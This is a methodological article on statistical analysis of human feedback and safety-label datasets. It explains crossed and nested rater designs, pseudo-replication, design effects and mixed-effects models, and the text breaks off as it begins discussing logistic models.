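# Repeated raters in human feedback data: nested and crossed designs, pseudo-replication and mixed-effects models

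## How raters, items and labels are arranged in feedback data

Human feedback data are records of people's judgements of texts, images and the output of AI models. Developers use them to train language models and to test whether a chatbot's replies are safe. Researchers also use them to compare the people who made the judgements, for example to see whether younger adults call more chatbot replies unsafe than older adults do, or whether Brazilians and Egyptians take offence at the same comments. A difference between two groups is easy to find, but it is harder to know how sure to be of it, because the data usually contain many judgements from far fewer people.

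A *rater* is the person who judges, an *item* is the thing they judge (such as a conversation, comment, image or pair of responses), and a *label* is one rater's judgement of one item. A *rater-group effect* is the average difference in labels between groups of raters. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, for example, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan for toxicity. The researchers estimated that the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for raters who identified as LGBTQ+ as for other raters whose remaining traits were the same.

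Any such figure is an estimate from a limited number of labels. Its *standard error* is how far the estimate would typically fall from the true value if the study were repeated many times. By convention, a difference of about two standard errors or more counts as statistically significant. A *false positive* is a difference that passes this test even though the two populations don't differ. When there is no real difference, this happens about one time in twenty, provided the standard error is correct. If the standard error is too small, false positives are much more common, and in publication they look the same as sound results.

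### Layouts of raters and items

Picture a grid with a row for every rater and a column for every item. Each label fills one cell, and the layout of a dataset is the pattern of filled cells. The names for the patterns come from experimental design. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, a review of psychological experiments, sorts studies by whether the people and the words, pictures or other targets they respond to are *crossed* or *nested*. The same two words cover feedback data, with some mixed cases. Take four raters, two in Brazil and two in Japan, and list the items that each of them judges under five layouts:

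| Rater | Fully crossed | Partly crossed | Batches | Nested by country | Nested by rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (Brazil) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Bruno (Brazil) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| Chiyo (Japan) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
| Daiki (Japan) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 7, 8 |

In a crossed design the same raters judge the same items, and the design is fully crossed if every rater judges every item. The best-known example in AI safety is DICES-350. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 raters in the United States all judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" to any of them made the overall label "unsafe". Having every rater judge every conversation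 was meant to make comparisons between groups of raters more trustworthy. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, call this layout rare, which makes sense because each added item needs a label from every rater. In the companion dataset, DICES-990, each of the 173 raters judged only a subset of the 990 conversations.

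Most crossed data are therefore only partly crossed, meaning that raters share some items with some other raters. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected judgements of offensiveness from 4,309 raters in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each rater labelled 40 items, including five plainly inoffensive control comments used to detect inattentive raters. Each of the 4,554 comments in the dataset received labels from at least three raters in each region, so at least 24 in all. Two raters may have no comments in common apart from the controls.

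The word "crossed" causes some confusion because a design can cross some factors but not others, so it helps to specify which ones. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, class D3CODE as a crossed design because raters from different countries judge each comment. Its regions and comments are fully crossed, but its individual raters and comments are far from fully crossed.

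Batches are a common arrangement in paid online labelling. Kumar and colleagues showed each rater 20 comments per survey, and the same five people always judged the same 20. Inside a batch the grid is a full block of five rows by twenty columns. If everyone did a single batch, the blocks would never touch. The totals suggest otherwise, though. Five labels on each of 107,620 comments make 538,100 labels, or about 31 per rater, so some people seem to have taken the survey more than once, and their rows tie separate blocks together. (The imbalance can be far larger than this: in some feedback datasets a few prolific raters supply most of the labels.)

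In a nested design, each rater has their own items, or each item has its own raters, with no overlap. Nesting can also occur between whole groups. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) examines how well image generators depict everyday customs in ten countries. Each country has its own 90 to 110 prompts and its own pool of at least 25 raters, three of whom judge each image. For example, only raters in India judge a picture of grandchildren touching their grandfather's feet at a temple. The layout within India is partly crossed, but India and Poland share no images or raters, so a gap in scores between them could come from the images as easily as from the raters.

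In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, conversations are nested within raters, so each conversation has a single rater but each rater has several conversations. Raters talked to language models about subjects of their own choosing. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the rater scored each answer on a slider that the software recorded as 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two responses per turn. In all, 1,396 raters held 8,011 conversations, about 5.7 each, and scored 68,371 responses, about 49 each. PRISM therefore has repeated raters and the problems that come with them, although Saakyan and colleagues write that each PRISM rater judged a single unique item. Their own table lists about 7,500 labels from 1,300 raters, which fits the figure of 5.7 conversations per rater.

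Whether a dataset is nested or crossed also depends on what counts as an item. PRISM is nested if the items are conversations, but substantially crossed if they are the 21 language models, because the average rater encountered about 14 of them.

| Dataset | Raters | Items | Labels | Labels per rater | Share of cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 | 350 conversations | 43,050 | 350 | 100% |
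| DICES-990 | 173 | 990 conversations | 72,104 | about 417 | 42% |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 4,554 comments | about 153,300 | about 36 | 0.8% |
| Stanford toxicity data (Kumar and colleagues) | 17,280 | 107,620 comments | about 538,100 | about 31 | 0.03% |
| CulturalFrames | 379 | about 3,500 images | about 9,900 | about 26 | 0.7% |
| PRISM | 1,396 | 68,371 responses | 68,371 | about 49 | 0.07% |

The label total for D3CODE and all the figures in the CulturalFrames row come from Saakyan and colleagues. The averages and shares are calculated from the totals. The DICES rows include raters whom the dataset's creators later dropped for poor work.

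An analyst can draw this grid only if the dataset has a stable identifier for each rater, and many datasets do not. Pandita and colleagues describe the lack of such identifiers as a persistent weakness of ordinary evaluation practice. NLPositionality, one of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined, identifies only sessions, and one person may have had several.

### Raters are nested in groups

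However raters and items are arranged, raters are nested in groups, because each person belongs to one country or one age band throughout the study (unless a birthday moves them into the next age band). For example, Ana is in Brazil and Daiki is in Japan in all five layouts.

Full crossing does not change this. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters from DICES-350 for reasons such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 49 were from Generation Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were from Generation X or older. A comparison of the youngest raters with the oldest uses 17,150 labels from 49 people and 9,450 labels from 27 people. Doubling the number of conversations would double the labels without adding any raters.

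The same goes for any condition that stays fixed throughout a rater's work. Davani and colleagues gave half of their raters a written definition of extremely offensive language and gave the other half none. Each rater stayed in one of these conditions for all 40 items, just as each rater was in one region. In PRISM, by contrast, many raters scored both of the language models in a given comparison. A harsh rater gives both models lower scores, so much of the harshness cancels out of the difference. If a harsh rater is in one group and a lenient rater is in the other, the difference between the groups includes the difference in harshness.

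### Pseudo-replication and intraclass correlation

DICES-350 has 123 raters, 43,050 labels and, by its builders' count of every answer within a label, 731,850 annotations. An analyst who uses the number of labels or annotations, rather than the number of raters, as the sample size for a rater-group effect commits *pseudo-replication*, which is counting repeated measurements of the same unit as if they were independent units.

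Hurlbert (1984) introduced the term "pseudoreplication" in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, using an example about rotting leaves. An experimenter wants to know whether maple leaves decompose at different rates under one metre and ten metres of lake water. They fill sixteen mesh bags with leaves and put eight at a single spot at each depth. A month later, a significance test on the sixteen bags shows a difference. The test is good evidence that the two spots differ, but it can't show that the two depths differ, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert treats the bags only as measuring instruments and the places where they lie as the experimental units.

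In feedback data, the labels correspond to the bags, the raters to the spots, and the age bands or countries to the depths. In both cases the researcher compares groups that already exist, rather than assigning ages to raters or depths to pieces of lake bed. Hurlbert attributed the mistake to the combination of a design with an unsuitable analysis. Collecting 350 labels from each person is fine, and DICES-350, with its 104 raters, is a far better study than the poorly designed one in the lake. The mistake is to base the standard error for a difference between groups of people only on the scatter among labels. Hurlbert found it in 27% of the 176 experimental studies in ecology that he checked, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

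How much harm the miscount does depends on how similar one rater's labels are to each other, which the *intraclass correlation* measures. Suppose a hundred adults weigh themselves on Monday and again on Thursday. Nearly all the variation in the two hundred readings is between people, and each person's two readings are similar, so the intraclass correlation is close to 1. If the same people each roll a die twice, it is close to 0, because one person's two rolls are, on average, no more alike than rolls by different people.

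For labels on a numerical scale, a convenient starting point is the base model that Saakyan and colleagues fit to their data:

H<sub>ij</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + u<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here H<sub>ij</sub> is the label that rater *i* gives to item *j*, and β<sub>0</sub> is the overall average. The term u<sub>i</sub> is the amount by which rater *i* tends to score above or below that average, v<sub>j</sub> is the corresponding amount for item *j*, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is whatever remains. If these parts vary independently of one another, the variance of a label is the sum of a rater variance, an item variance and a residual variance. Two labels from one rater on different items have only u<sub>i</sub> in common, so their covariance is the rater variance. Dividing by the total variance gives their correlation:

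intraclass correlation = σ²<sub>rater</sub> / (σ²<sub>rater</sub> + σ²<sub>item</sub> + σ²<sub>ε</sub>)

This fraction is also the share of total variance that comes from stable differences between raters. If the rater variance were 0.2 and the other two variances were 0.3 and 0.5, the intraclass correlation would be 0.2, and a fifth of the variance in the labels would come from differences between raters.

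This number depends on the items as well as the raters. If the same people rate a more varied set of items, the item variance grows and the fraction falls, even though nobody has changed their mind. A high value could mean that raters disagree about what is unsafe, or that they agree but use the scale differently.

### Three positions

Researchers who want a standard error for a rater-group effect can handle repeated raters in three main ways. The first is to count each label as a separate observation. Kumar and colleagues start this way, treating every rating as a separate yes-or-no trial, although their model also has a dispersion parameter that may absorb some of the similarity among one person's labels. The second is to model raters as random effects, which means treating each rater's deviation from the average as a draw from a population of possible raters and estimating how much that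 population varies. Saakyan and colleagues do this for all eight of their datasets and include random effects for items as well. The third is to resample whole raters, drawing people at random with all of their labels and measuring how much the result changes between draws. Pandita and colleagues do this when comparing AI models, and they argue that analyses which ignore the link between one rater's labels produce p-values that are too small.

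## The case for counting every label as an observation, and the error it produces

Suppose ten younger and ten older raters all judge the same 100 conversations on a numerical scale of how unsafe they are. Each group produces 1,000 labels, and the younger group's average is 0.2 higher. Once the differences between conversations are removed, the labels have a variance of 1, of which 0.1 comes from stable differences between raters and 0.9 from everything else. An analyst who counts every label as a separate observation gets a standard error of about 0.045 for the gap between the groups. The gap is then about 4.5 standard errors, and if the labels were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than once in 100,000 studies.

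The labels are not independent, and the correct standard error is more than three times as large. Counting each label as an observation still has advantages, and some researchers in ecology and animal behaviour have argued that pseudo-replication is a false problem.

### What counting labels gets right

The estimate of 0.2 is sound, so counting labels is fine for anyone who wants only a best guess at the size of the gap. When every rater supplies the same number of labels, a group's average over 1,000 labels equals the average of its ten raters' averages, so an analyst who models raters or resamples them gets the same 0.2. Having few raters makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. If researchers repeated the study many times with new raters drawn at random from the same two populations, the estimates would centre on the true difference. If some raters supply many more labels than others,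 the two averages can differ, and the analyst must decide how much weight to give each person.

The tests are also simple. A t-test, chi-squared test or rank-sum test takes one line of code and leaves the analyst few choices, so other people can easily check it. A mixed-effects model requires the analyst to decide which terms to include, and the software sometimes fails to find a stable solution.

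Missing rater identifiers can also prevent an analyst from grouping labels by rater. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters choose the better of two responses and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to audit such data and notes that rater identifiers are not reliably available. Without them, the practical alternative to a label-level test may be not to run a test.

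Lastly, the labels in some datasets may be close to independent. If each person judges only two or three items, or if people hardly differ in how harshly they judge, treating labels as separate observations introduces little error.

### The dispute over pseudo-replication

In 1984 Hurlbert formally defined pseudo-replication as testing for an effect with an "error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered", a definition that covers more than repeated measurements. The analyst compares a difference with the wrong kind of scatter. Hurlbert's leaf-bag example has only one spot at each depth, so the data don't contain the right kind.

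Repeated raters are closer to what Hurlbert named "sacrificial" pseudoreplication. Here the experimenter does have several genuine units in each condition but pools their measurements before the test, and so sacrifices the information about how much the units differ. Hurlbert made up an example about whether foxes change the sex ratio of mice, with two field plots in each condition. The 35 mice caught in one plot are 35 independent observations of that plot, and the 16 mice caught in the second plot under the same condition are 16 independent observations of theirs. The pooled 51 are not independent, because they form two sets of related observations. A chi-squared test on the pooled counts indicates that foxes matter, but the result comes from a single plot with an unusual sex ratio. A pooled test on "safe" and "unsafe" labels can go wrong in the same way if one group happens to include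 a very strict rater. (Hurlbert's list of offending studies includes a paper of his own from 1971.)

In *Logic of experiments in ecology*, the ecologist Oksanen (2001) asked whether pseudo-replication was a "pseudoissue". He was thinking of experiments on large natural systems, which researchers often lack the resources to repeat. He argued that shrinking an experiment to make room for replicates may leave it too small to test the hypothesis, and that other teams can always repeat a large experiment elsewhere and combine the results. Hurlbert accepted that single-unit experiments are sometimes the only option, but he objected to significance tests on them. Oksanen thought leaving out the statistics was rude to readers, who need some way to tell a pattern from scatter.

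He backed this up with a small piece of probability. Let p<sub>s</sub> be the probability that sampling error and random variation within the sites would produce the observed difference, and p<sub>l</sub> the probability that some local factor other than the treatment would. The probability of seeing the difference when the treatment does nothing is then:

p<sub>0</sub> = p<sub>s</sub> + p<sub>l</sub> − p<sub>s</sub>p<sub>l</sub>

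Researchers can calculate p<sub>s</sub> statistically, but they have to judge p<sub>l</sub> from knowledge of the ecosystem. If experienced ecologists agree that p<sub>l</sub> is about zero, the ordinary significance test is enough.

This defence is reasonable for an experiment on one lake, but it doesn't apply to raters. The counterpart of p<sub>l</sub> is the probability that the gap comes from the personal habits of the particular people in each group, and with ten people per group nobody could put that near zero. There is also no need to guess, because a dataset with many raters per group already contains the replication that a single-lake experiment lacks. Oksanen himself wrote that replication is logically necessary when background variation is large and uneven enough to override the predicted contrast. In the example of the two age groups, the standard deviation of raters' personal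 tendencies is √0.1, or about 0.32, which is larger than the gap of 0.2.

The two ecologists later came to disagree somewhat less. Twenty years after his original review, Hurlbert pointed out that valid tests exist for some kinds of experiment without replicated treatments. In *The devil lies in details*, Oksanen conceded that the label "pseudoreplication" is warranted when researchers present a contrast as a statistically demonstrated effect even though sloppy design could explain it.

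A similar argument took place in animal behaviour in 2009. In *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, Schank and Koehnle accepted that the idea of pseudoreplication had originally drawn attention to important concerns. They objected that it had become a doctrine for accepting or rejecting manuscripts and research proposals, with very little critical analysis behind it. The journal published several commentaries alongside the article. Hurlbert, who wrote one of them and was not neutral, reported that only one of the other three broadly agreed with the critique. Those by Freeberg and Lucas and by Wiley did not.

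Coss (2009), the commentator who agreed, made the most useful point for feedback data in *Pseudoreplication conventions are testable hypotheses*. He argued that claims about lost independence, including the claim that repeated sampling over time reduces the number of independent replicates, are hypotheses that need empirical confirmation. He was right, because whether one rater's labels resemble each other is an empirical question, and the intraclass correlation measures how much they do. If that correlation were exactly zero, it would be correct to count every label as an observation.

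Researchers who study people and animals now apply the term pseudo-replication to repeated measurements. Lazic, in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, includes multiple observations on the same subjects in his definition. Waller, Warmelink and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudoreplication*, warn that many data points from a few animals create a false impression of representing the population better. They were writing about primate communication, where a study may record many gestures or calls from a handful of apes.

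### Where the error comes from

The base model from the previous section, with a group difference added, splits the observed gap between two groups A and B into four parts:

observed gap = true difference + (ū<sub>A</sub> − ū<sub>B</sub>) + (v̄<sub>A</sub> − v̄<sub>B</sub>) + (ε̄<sub>A</sub> − ε̄<sub>B</sub>)

Here ū is the average of the rater deviations in a group, v̄ is the average of the item deviations, and ε̄ is the average of whatever remains. Both groups judged the same 100 conversations, so v̄<sub>A</sub> and v̄<sub>B</sub> are equal and cancel. An appalling conversation raises the average label in both groups by the same amount. The rater deviations don't cancel, because no rater belongs to both groups.

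Item effects cancel completely only if they are the same for both groups. A joke about pensioners might bother older raters far more than younger ones, in which case the gap between the groups depends partly on which jokes the researchers happened to include. A mixed-effects model can include a term for this, but the calculation below leaves it out.

Let m be the number of labels from each rater, σ² the variance of a label after removing item differences, and r the intraclass correlation. Because item differences have cancelled, r here is the rater variance divided by the rater and residual variance only, which makes it 0.1 in the example. The variance of one rater's average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ², divided by m²:

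variance of a rater's average = [mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the labels were independent, the variance would be just σ²/m. The remaining factor is the *design effect*, the factor by which the true variance of an estimate exceeds the variance computed as if labels were independent:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Averaging over more raters divides both variances by the same number, so the factor also applies to the group averages and to the gap between them.

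With 100 labels per rater and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 2,000 labels are therefore only as informative about the gap as about 183 independent ones (2,000 / 10.9).

Adding the variance components gives the same result. In each group, the rater deviations contribute 0.1/10 = 0.01 to the variance of the average, and the residuals contribute 0.9/1,000 = 0.0009, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only ten raters per group. The variances for the two groups sum to 0.0218, and the square root is 0.148.

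| | Counting labels | Counting raters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gap | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Standard error | 0.045 | 0.148 |
| Test statistic | z ≈ 4.5 | t ≈ 1.35, with 18 degrees of freedom |
| p-value | below 0.00001 | about 0.19 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.11 to 0.29 | −0.11 to 0.51 |

The 18 degrees of freedom are the 20 raters minus one for each of the two group averages. When we count raters rather than labels, the data are compatible with a gap of half a point and also with a small gap in the opposite direction.

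Even if the two populations don't differ, the observed gap will vary around zero across repeated studies, with a standard deviation of 0.148. The analyst who counts labels declares any gap beyond about 0.088 significant, because that is 1.96 times their calculated standard error. Gaps that large occur in about 55% of studies, so the false positive rate is about 55% instead of the intended 5%.

### How the error grows with labels per rater

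The false-positive rate depends on the number of labels per rater and on the intraclass correlation. The following table gives the approximate rate for a label-level test with a nominal rate of 5%, calculated from the design effect:

| Labels per rater | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| 100 | 16% | 55% | 72% |
| 350 (as in DICES-350) | 35% | 74% | 85% |

The table leaves out the number of raters because the label-level standard error is too small by the same factor however many there are. Recruiting 1,000 people instead of 20 makes the estimated gap much more precise, but the label-level standard error shrinks in the same proportion. A large dataset therefore doesn't prevent this error if each person has labelled many items.

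Collecting more labels from the same people raises the false-positive rate. If the 20 raters each judged 1,000 conversations instead of 100, the 20,000 labels would carry as much information as about 198 independent ones, up from 183, and the false-positive rate would rise to about 85%. The labels could never carry more information than 200 independent ones, the number of raters divided by the intraclass correlation, however many conversations each rater judged.

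The column for r = 0.01 matters for Coss's argument that dependence needs empirical confirmation. A researcher could overlook a correlation that small, yet with 350 labels per rater it multiplies the false-positive rate by seven. It is therefore risky to test whether raters differ significantly and treat their labels as independent if the test comes out negative. Hurlbert found that ecologists did something similar when they tested whether two plots under the same condition differed and pooled the data if they didn't. He considered that test irrelevant because no two plots in the field are identical, which is surely true of people as well.

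The figures assume that the analyst has removed the differences between items before running the test. A test on raw labels leaves the item variance in, which inflates the label-level standard error. If the item variance in the example were 0.5, the standard error would be 0.055 instead of 0.045, and false positives would fall from 55% to about 47%. The two mistakes partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out completely.

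Simplicity is a weak argument for counting every label, at least when the data are balanced and have identifiers. Hurlbert recommended averaging the measurements from each unit and running an ordinary test on the averages. He thought this was less prone to mistakes than more elaborate methods, such as a nested analysis of variance, and equally good at detecting an effect. In the example, this means a t-test on 20 numbers, which is as easy to run and check as one on 2,000.

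Missing identifiers are a more serious obstacle, but a reader can often make a rough correction. If a paper gives the total numbers of labels and raters, the reader can calculate the average number of labels per rater and try different values of r. In the example, the gap of 0.2 stays significant only if r is below about 0.04. A reader who thinks raters differ more than that should not rely on the reported p-value. The calculation is only approximate when raters supply unequal numbers of labels.

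### A current example: *ModelCitizens*

Label-level tests still appear in recent work on rater groups, although it can be hard to tell from a paper what the researchers counted. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied whether people in the group a post targets judge its toxicity differently from people outside that group. They took 2,520 machine-generated posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people, and made further versions by adding an invented online conversation around the post, which gave 6,822 posts in all. Three in-group raters and three out-group raters scored each post's toxicity from 1 to 5.

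Suvarna and colleagues compared the in-group and out-group ratings with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the ratings together and checks whether one group's ratings rank higher than chance would explain. The test is valid only if the ratings are independent. The researchers report significant differences (p < 0.01), but describe them as weak for posts about Latinos and Mexicans. Out-group raters gave higher toxicity scores than in-group raters to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower scores to posts about Asians.

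The researchers write that they ran the test "on these ratings", by which they seem to mean the individual ratings whose distributions they plot for each target group. They don't give the number of observations in the test, or mention averaging by rater or a term for raters, so they probably counted each rating as one observation.

The dataset has about 40,000 ratings from 828 people, or just under 50 each. If r were 0.1 and each person's ratings all concerned one target group, the design effect would be about 5.8, and a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 1% would have a real rate of about 29%. With r at 0.02, the real rate would be about 7%. Both rates would be lower if people rated posts about several target groups, since fewer of their ratings would enter each test. A rank-sum test on raw ratings also leaves in the variation between posts, which would lower both rates too.

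The paper doesn't report r, but it does report agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. Raters disagreed a lot, but we can't tell from alpha whether the same people were always the harsh ones or whether the disagreement changed from post to post. Only the first kind of disagreement would raise r.

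The differences in *ModelCitizens* may well be real, and their direction remains the best available estimate. But the reported p-value is weak evidence that in-group and out-group raters differ in general, beyond the people who took part. An analyst with rater identifiers could test this by subtracting each post's average rating from its individual ratings, averaging the remainders for each rater, and comparing those averages between the groups. A mixed-effects model would do much the same in one step.

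### Raters who share a vendor or a region

Raters can also resemble one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned that people who label data for the same vendor, in the same region and under the same stressful conditions may shift their preferences in the same direction. To illustrate how this would affect the evidence, they apply the design effect to clusters of raters. For simplicity they assume one label per rater, so the cluster replaces the rater in the earlier formula and m is the number of people in the cluster.

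In their example, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, and the correlation within a cluster is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters are worth about 48 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth about 25. Hiring more people into the same clusters would hardly help, because five clusters with a correlation of 0.1 can never be worth more than 50 independent raters. If each person also supplied many labels, the labels from the same person would be correlated too.

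The worst design for comparing rater groups gives each group its own vendor. If one contractor supplied all the Brazilian raters and another supplied all the Japanese raters, a difference between the countries could be due to the contractors' training or working conditions. Counting raters correctly would not separate the effects of country and vendor, because each country would still have only one vendor, just as Hurlbert's lake had only one spot per depth.

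Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish the precision of an average from its bias. Suppose strain affects 10% of labels and raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of response by 10 percentage points in those labels. The overall preference for that kind of response then shifts by one percentage point, whatever the correlation between raters, and a larger standard error does not remove that shift.

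All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that the intraclass correlation among RLHF raters "has not been directly measured", and they chose 0.1 and 0.2 to show how much depends on it. Most of their evidence that data workers share stressful conditions comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little comes from ranking model responses. Measuring the correlation would require preference data that identify the rater and the vendor or site behind each label.

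## The case for mixed-effects models with raters and items as random effects

Comparing raters' average labels works well when everyone judges the same items, but in most feedback data they don't. A D3CODE rater sees 40 of several thousand comments. A rater with a high average offensiveness score may be a harsh judge or may have received unusually offensive comments. A mixed-effects model can usually separate these two explanations because other people judged the same comments. The model is a regression that includes both *fixed effects* and *random effects*. Fixed effects are coefficients of interest in their own right, such as the difference between two age groups, and random effects are the deviations of individual raters and items.

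### From words to raters

The idea of treating both people and materials as samples comes from research on language. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs and shows 30 people the same 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Psychologists had long allowed for differences between people. Clark (1973), building on Coleman (1964), argued that they should also allow for differences between words, because the experimenter may happen to have picked easy nouns. A test that doesn't allow for these differences treats the 20 nouns as if they were all the nouns in the language.

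Clark proposed a statistic, min-F′, that accounts for both sources of variation at once. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) recount in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that researchers thought it too cautious and settled on a looser rule, which required a result to be significant in separate analyses by person and by word. Forster and Dickinson simulated these tests in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, either analysis alone produced at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. They also confirmed that min-F′ can be very conservative, meaning it misses real effects.

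*Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) introduced language researchers to a single model that replaces separate by-subject and by-item analyses. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) made the case for such models to social psychologists, whose "stimuli" are often faces or short descriptions of people.

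Psychologists usually accounted for differences between people but overlooked differences between words. Analyses of feedback data more often overlook differences between raters. The same model addresses both problems because it treats raters and items symmetrically.

### Building the model

Adding a group coefficient to the base model gives:

H<sub>ij</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>G<sub>i</sub> + u<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

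In a comparison of two age groups, G<sub>i</sub> is 0 if rater *i* is in the older group and 1 if they are in the younger group. The intercept β<sub>0</sub> is then the older group's average label, and the group coefficient β<sub>1</sub> is the gap between the groups. Suppose β<sub>0</sub> is 2.5 on a five-point scale of how unsafe a conversation is, and β<sub>1</sub> is 0.2. If a younger rater is 0.4 points harsher than their group's average, and the conversation they judge is 0.8 points more unsafe than average, the model predicts a label of 2.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 3.9. If the rater gives the conversation a 4, the residual ε<sub>ij</sub> is 0.1.

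With a group coefficient in the model, the rater variance measures how much harshness varies among raters in the same group. The residual variance includes both a rater's dislike of a specific item and the rater's inconsistency. Separating those two would require the same rater to judge the same item more than once.

The model assumes that the rater deviations are normally distributed with mean zero. An analyst who instead gave every rater a fixed coefficient could not estimate β<sub>1</sub>, because the rater coefficients would already contain the difference between the groups. Comparing groups of people therefore requires some assumption about how people within a group vary.

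The usual way to estimate the variances is *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood looks for the parameter values that make the observed labels most probable, but it makes the variances slightly too small because it treats the estimated group averages as if they were the true ones. REML corrects for this, much as dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects an ordinary sample variance. When every rater judges the same *m* items, the REML estimate is simple (unless it comes out negative, which is discussed below):

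estimated σ²<sub>rater</sub> = s² − (estimated σ²<sub>ε</sub>)/m

Here s² is the variance of the raters' averages within their groups. Some of that variance is noise that has not averaged out, and the second term subtracts it. In the earlier example with 20 raters and 100 conversations, s² would typically be about 0.109 and the residual variance 0.9, so the estimate is 0.109 − 0.009 = 0.1. Ordinary maximum likelihood would give about 0.089.

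The Bayesian alternative starts with a prior distribution for each parameter, for example one in which the standard deviation between raters is probably below one point, and updates it with the data. This gives a range of plausible rater variances instead of a single estimate, and the uncertainty about β<sub>1</sub> reflects that range.

With *n* raters in each group who all judge the same *m* items, the variance of the estimated group coefficient is:

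variance of estimated β<sub>1</sub> = 2σ²<sub>rater</sub>/n + 2σ²<sub>ε</sub>/(nm)

Both terms shrink as *n* grows. In the earlier example the standard error is 0.148, and having 40 raters per group instead of 10 would halve it.

### The formula in R

The function `lmer`, in the widely used R package lme4, fits this model. It needs a table with one row per label:

```r
library(lme4)
lmer(rating ~ group + (1 | rater) + (1 + group | item), data = labels)
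```

The name before the tilde is the outcome, and everything after it helps to predict that outcome. The word `group` on its own is the fixed effect β<sub>1</sub>. R adds the intercept β<sub>0</sub> and the residual automatically. Each pair of brackets holds random effects, with the terms to the left of the vertical bar varying across the units named to its right. In `(1 | rater)`, the 1 stands for an intercept, so every rater has their own overall level, u<sub>i</sub>. In `(1 + group | item)`, every item has its own overall level and its own gap between the groups, and the software also estimates the correlation between the two.

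The rater column must hold a unique identifier for each person. If Brazil and Japan each have a "rater 7", `lmer` will treat them as one person.

The item's own gap is a *random slope*. It adds a term w<sub>j</sub>G<sub>i</sub> to the equation, so that the gap on item *j* is β<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>j</sub>. The joke about pensioners in the previous section, for example, would have an unusual w<sub>j</sub>. The slope adds σ²<sub>w</sub>/m to the variance of the estimated gap, where σ²<sub>w</sub> is the variance of w<sub>j</sub>. How much this matters depends on the numbers of raters and items. Suppose the gap varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other variances are as before:

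| Raters per group | Conversations | Standard error without the item slope | Standard error with the item slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.148 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.195 | 0.251 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.019 | 0.159 |

In the last row, leaving out the slope makes the standard error about eight times too small. A thousand people per group are enough to estimate very precisely how two populations differ on ten particular conversations, but adding more people doesn't make those ten more representative of conversations in general.

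A group slope over raters, `(1 + group | rater)`, makes no sense here, because it would describe how much the effect of being in the younger group varies from person to person, and nobody has labelled the items as a member of both groups. Barr and colleagues' general rule is that a unit needs only a random intercept if it appears under one condition, but also needs a random slope for condition if it appears several times under each. The software may fit a group slope over raters anyway, but the result could at most reflect a difference between the two groups in how much harshness varies among their raters.

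The rule gives different formulas for other designs. In CulturalFrames each image belongs to one country, so an analysis of country differences can't include a country slope over images either, and the item term has to be `(1 | item)`. In a comparison of two chatbots in which every rater scores both, raters may differ in which one they prefer, so the formula needs `(1 + chatbot | rater)`.

### Safety labels, rating scales and preferences

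Many safety labels are simply "safe" or "unsafe". A logistic version of the model handles them by predicting the log-odds of "unsafe", which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of that label:

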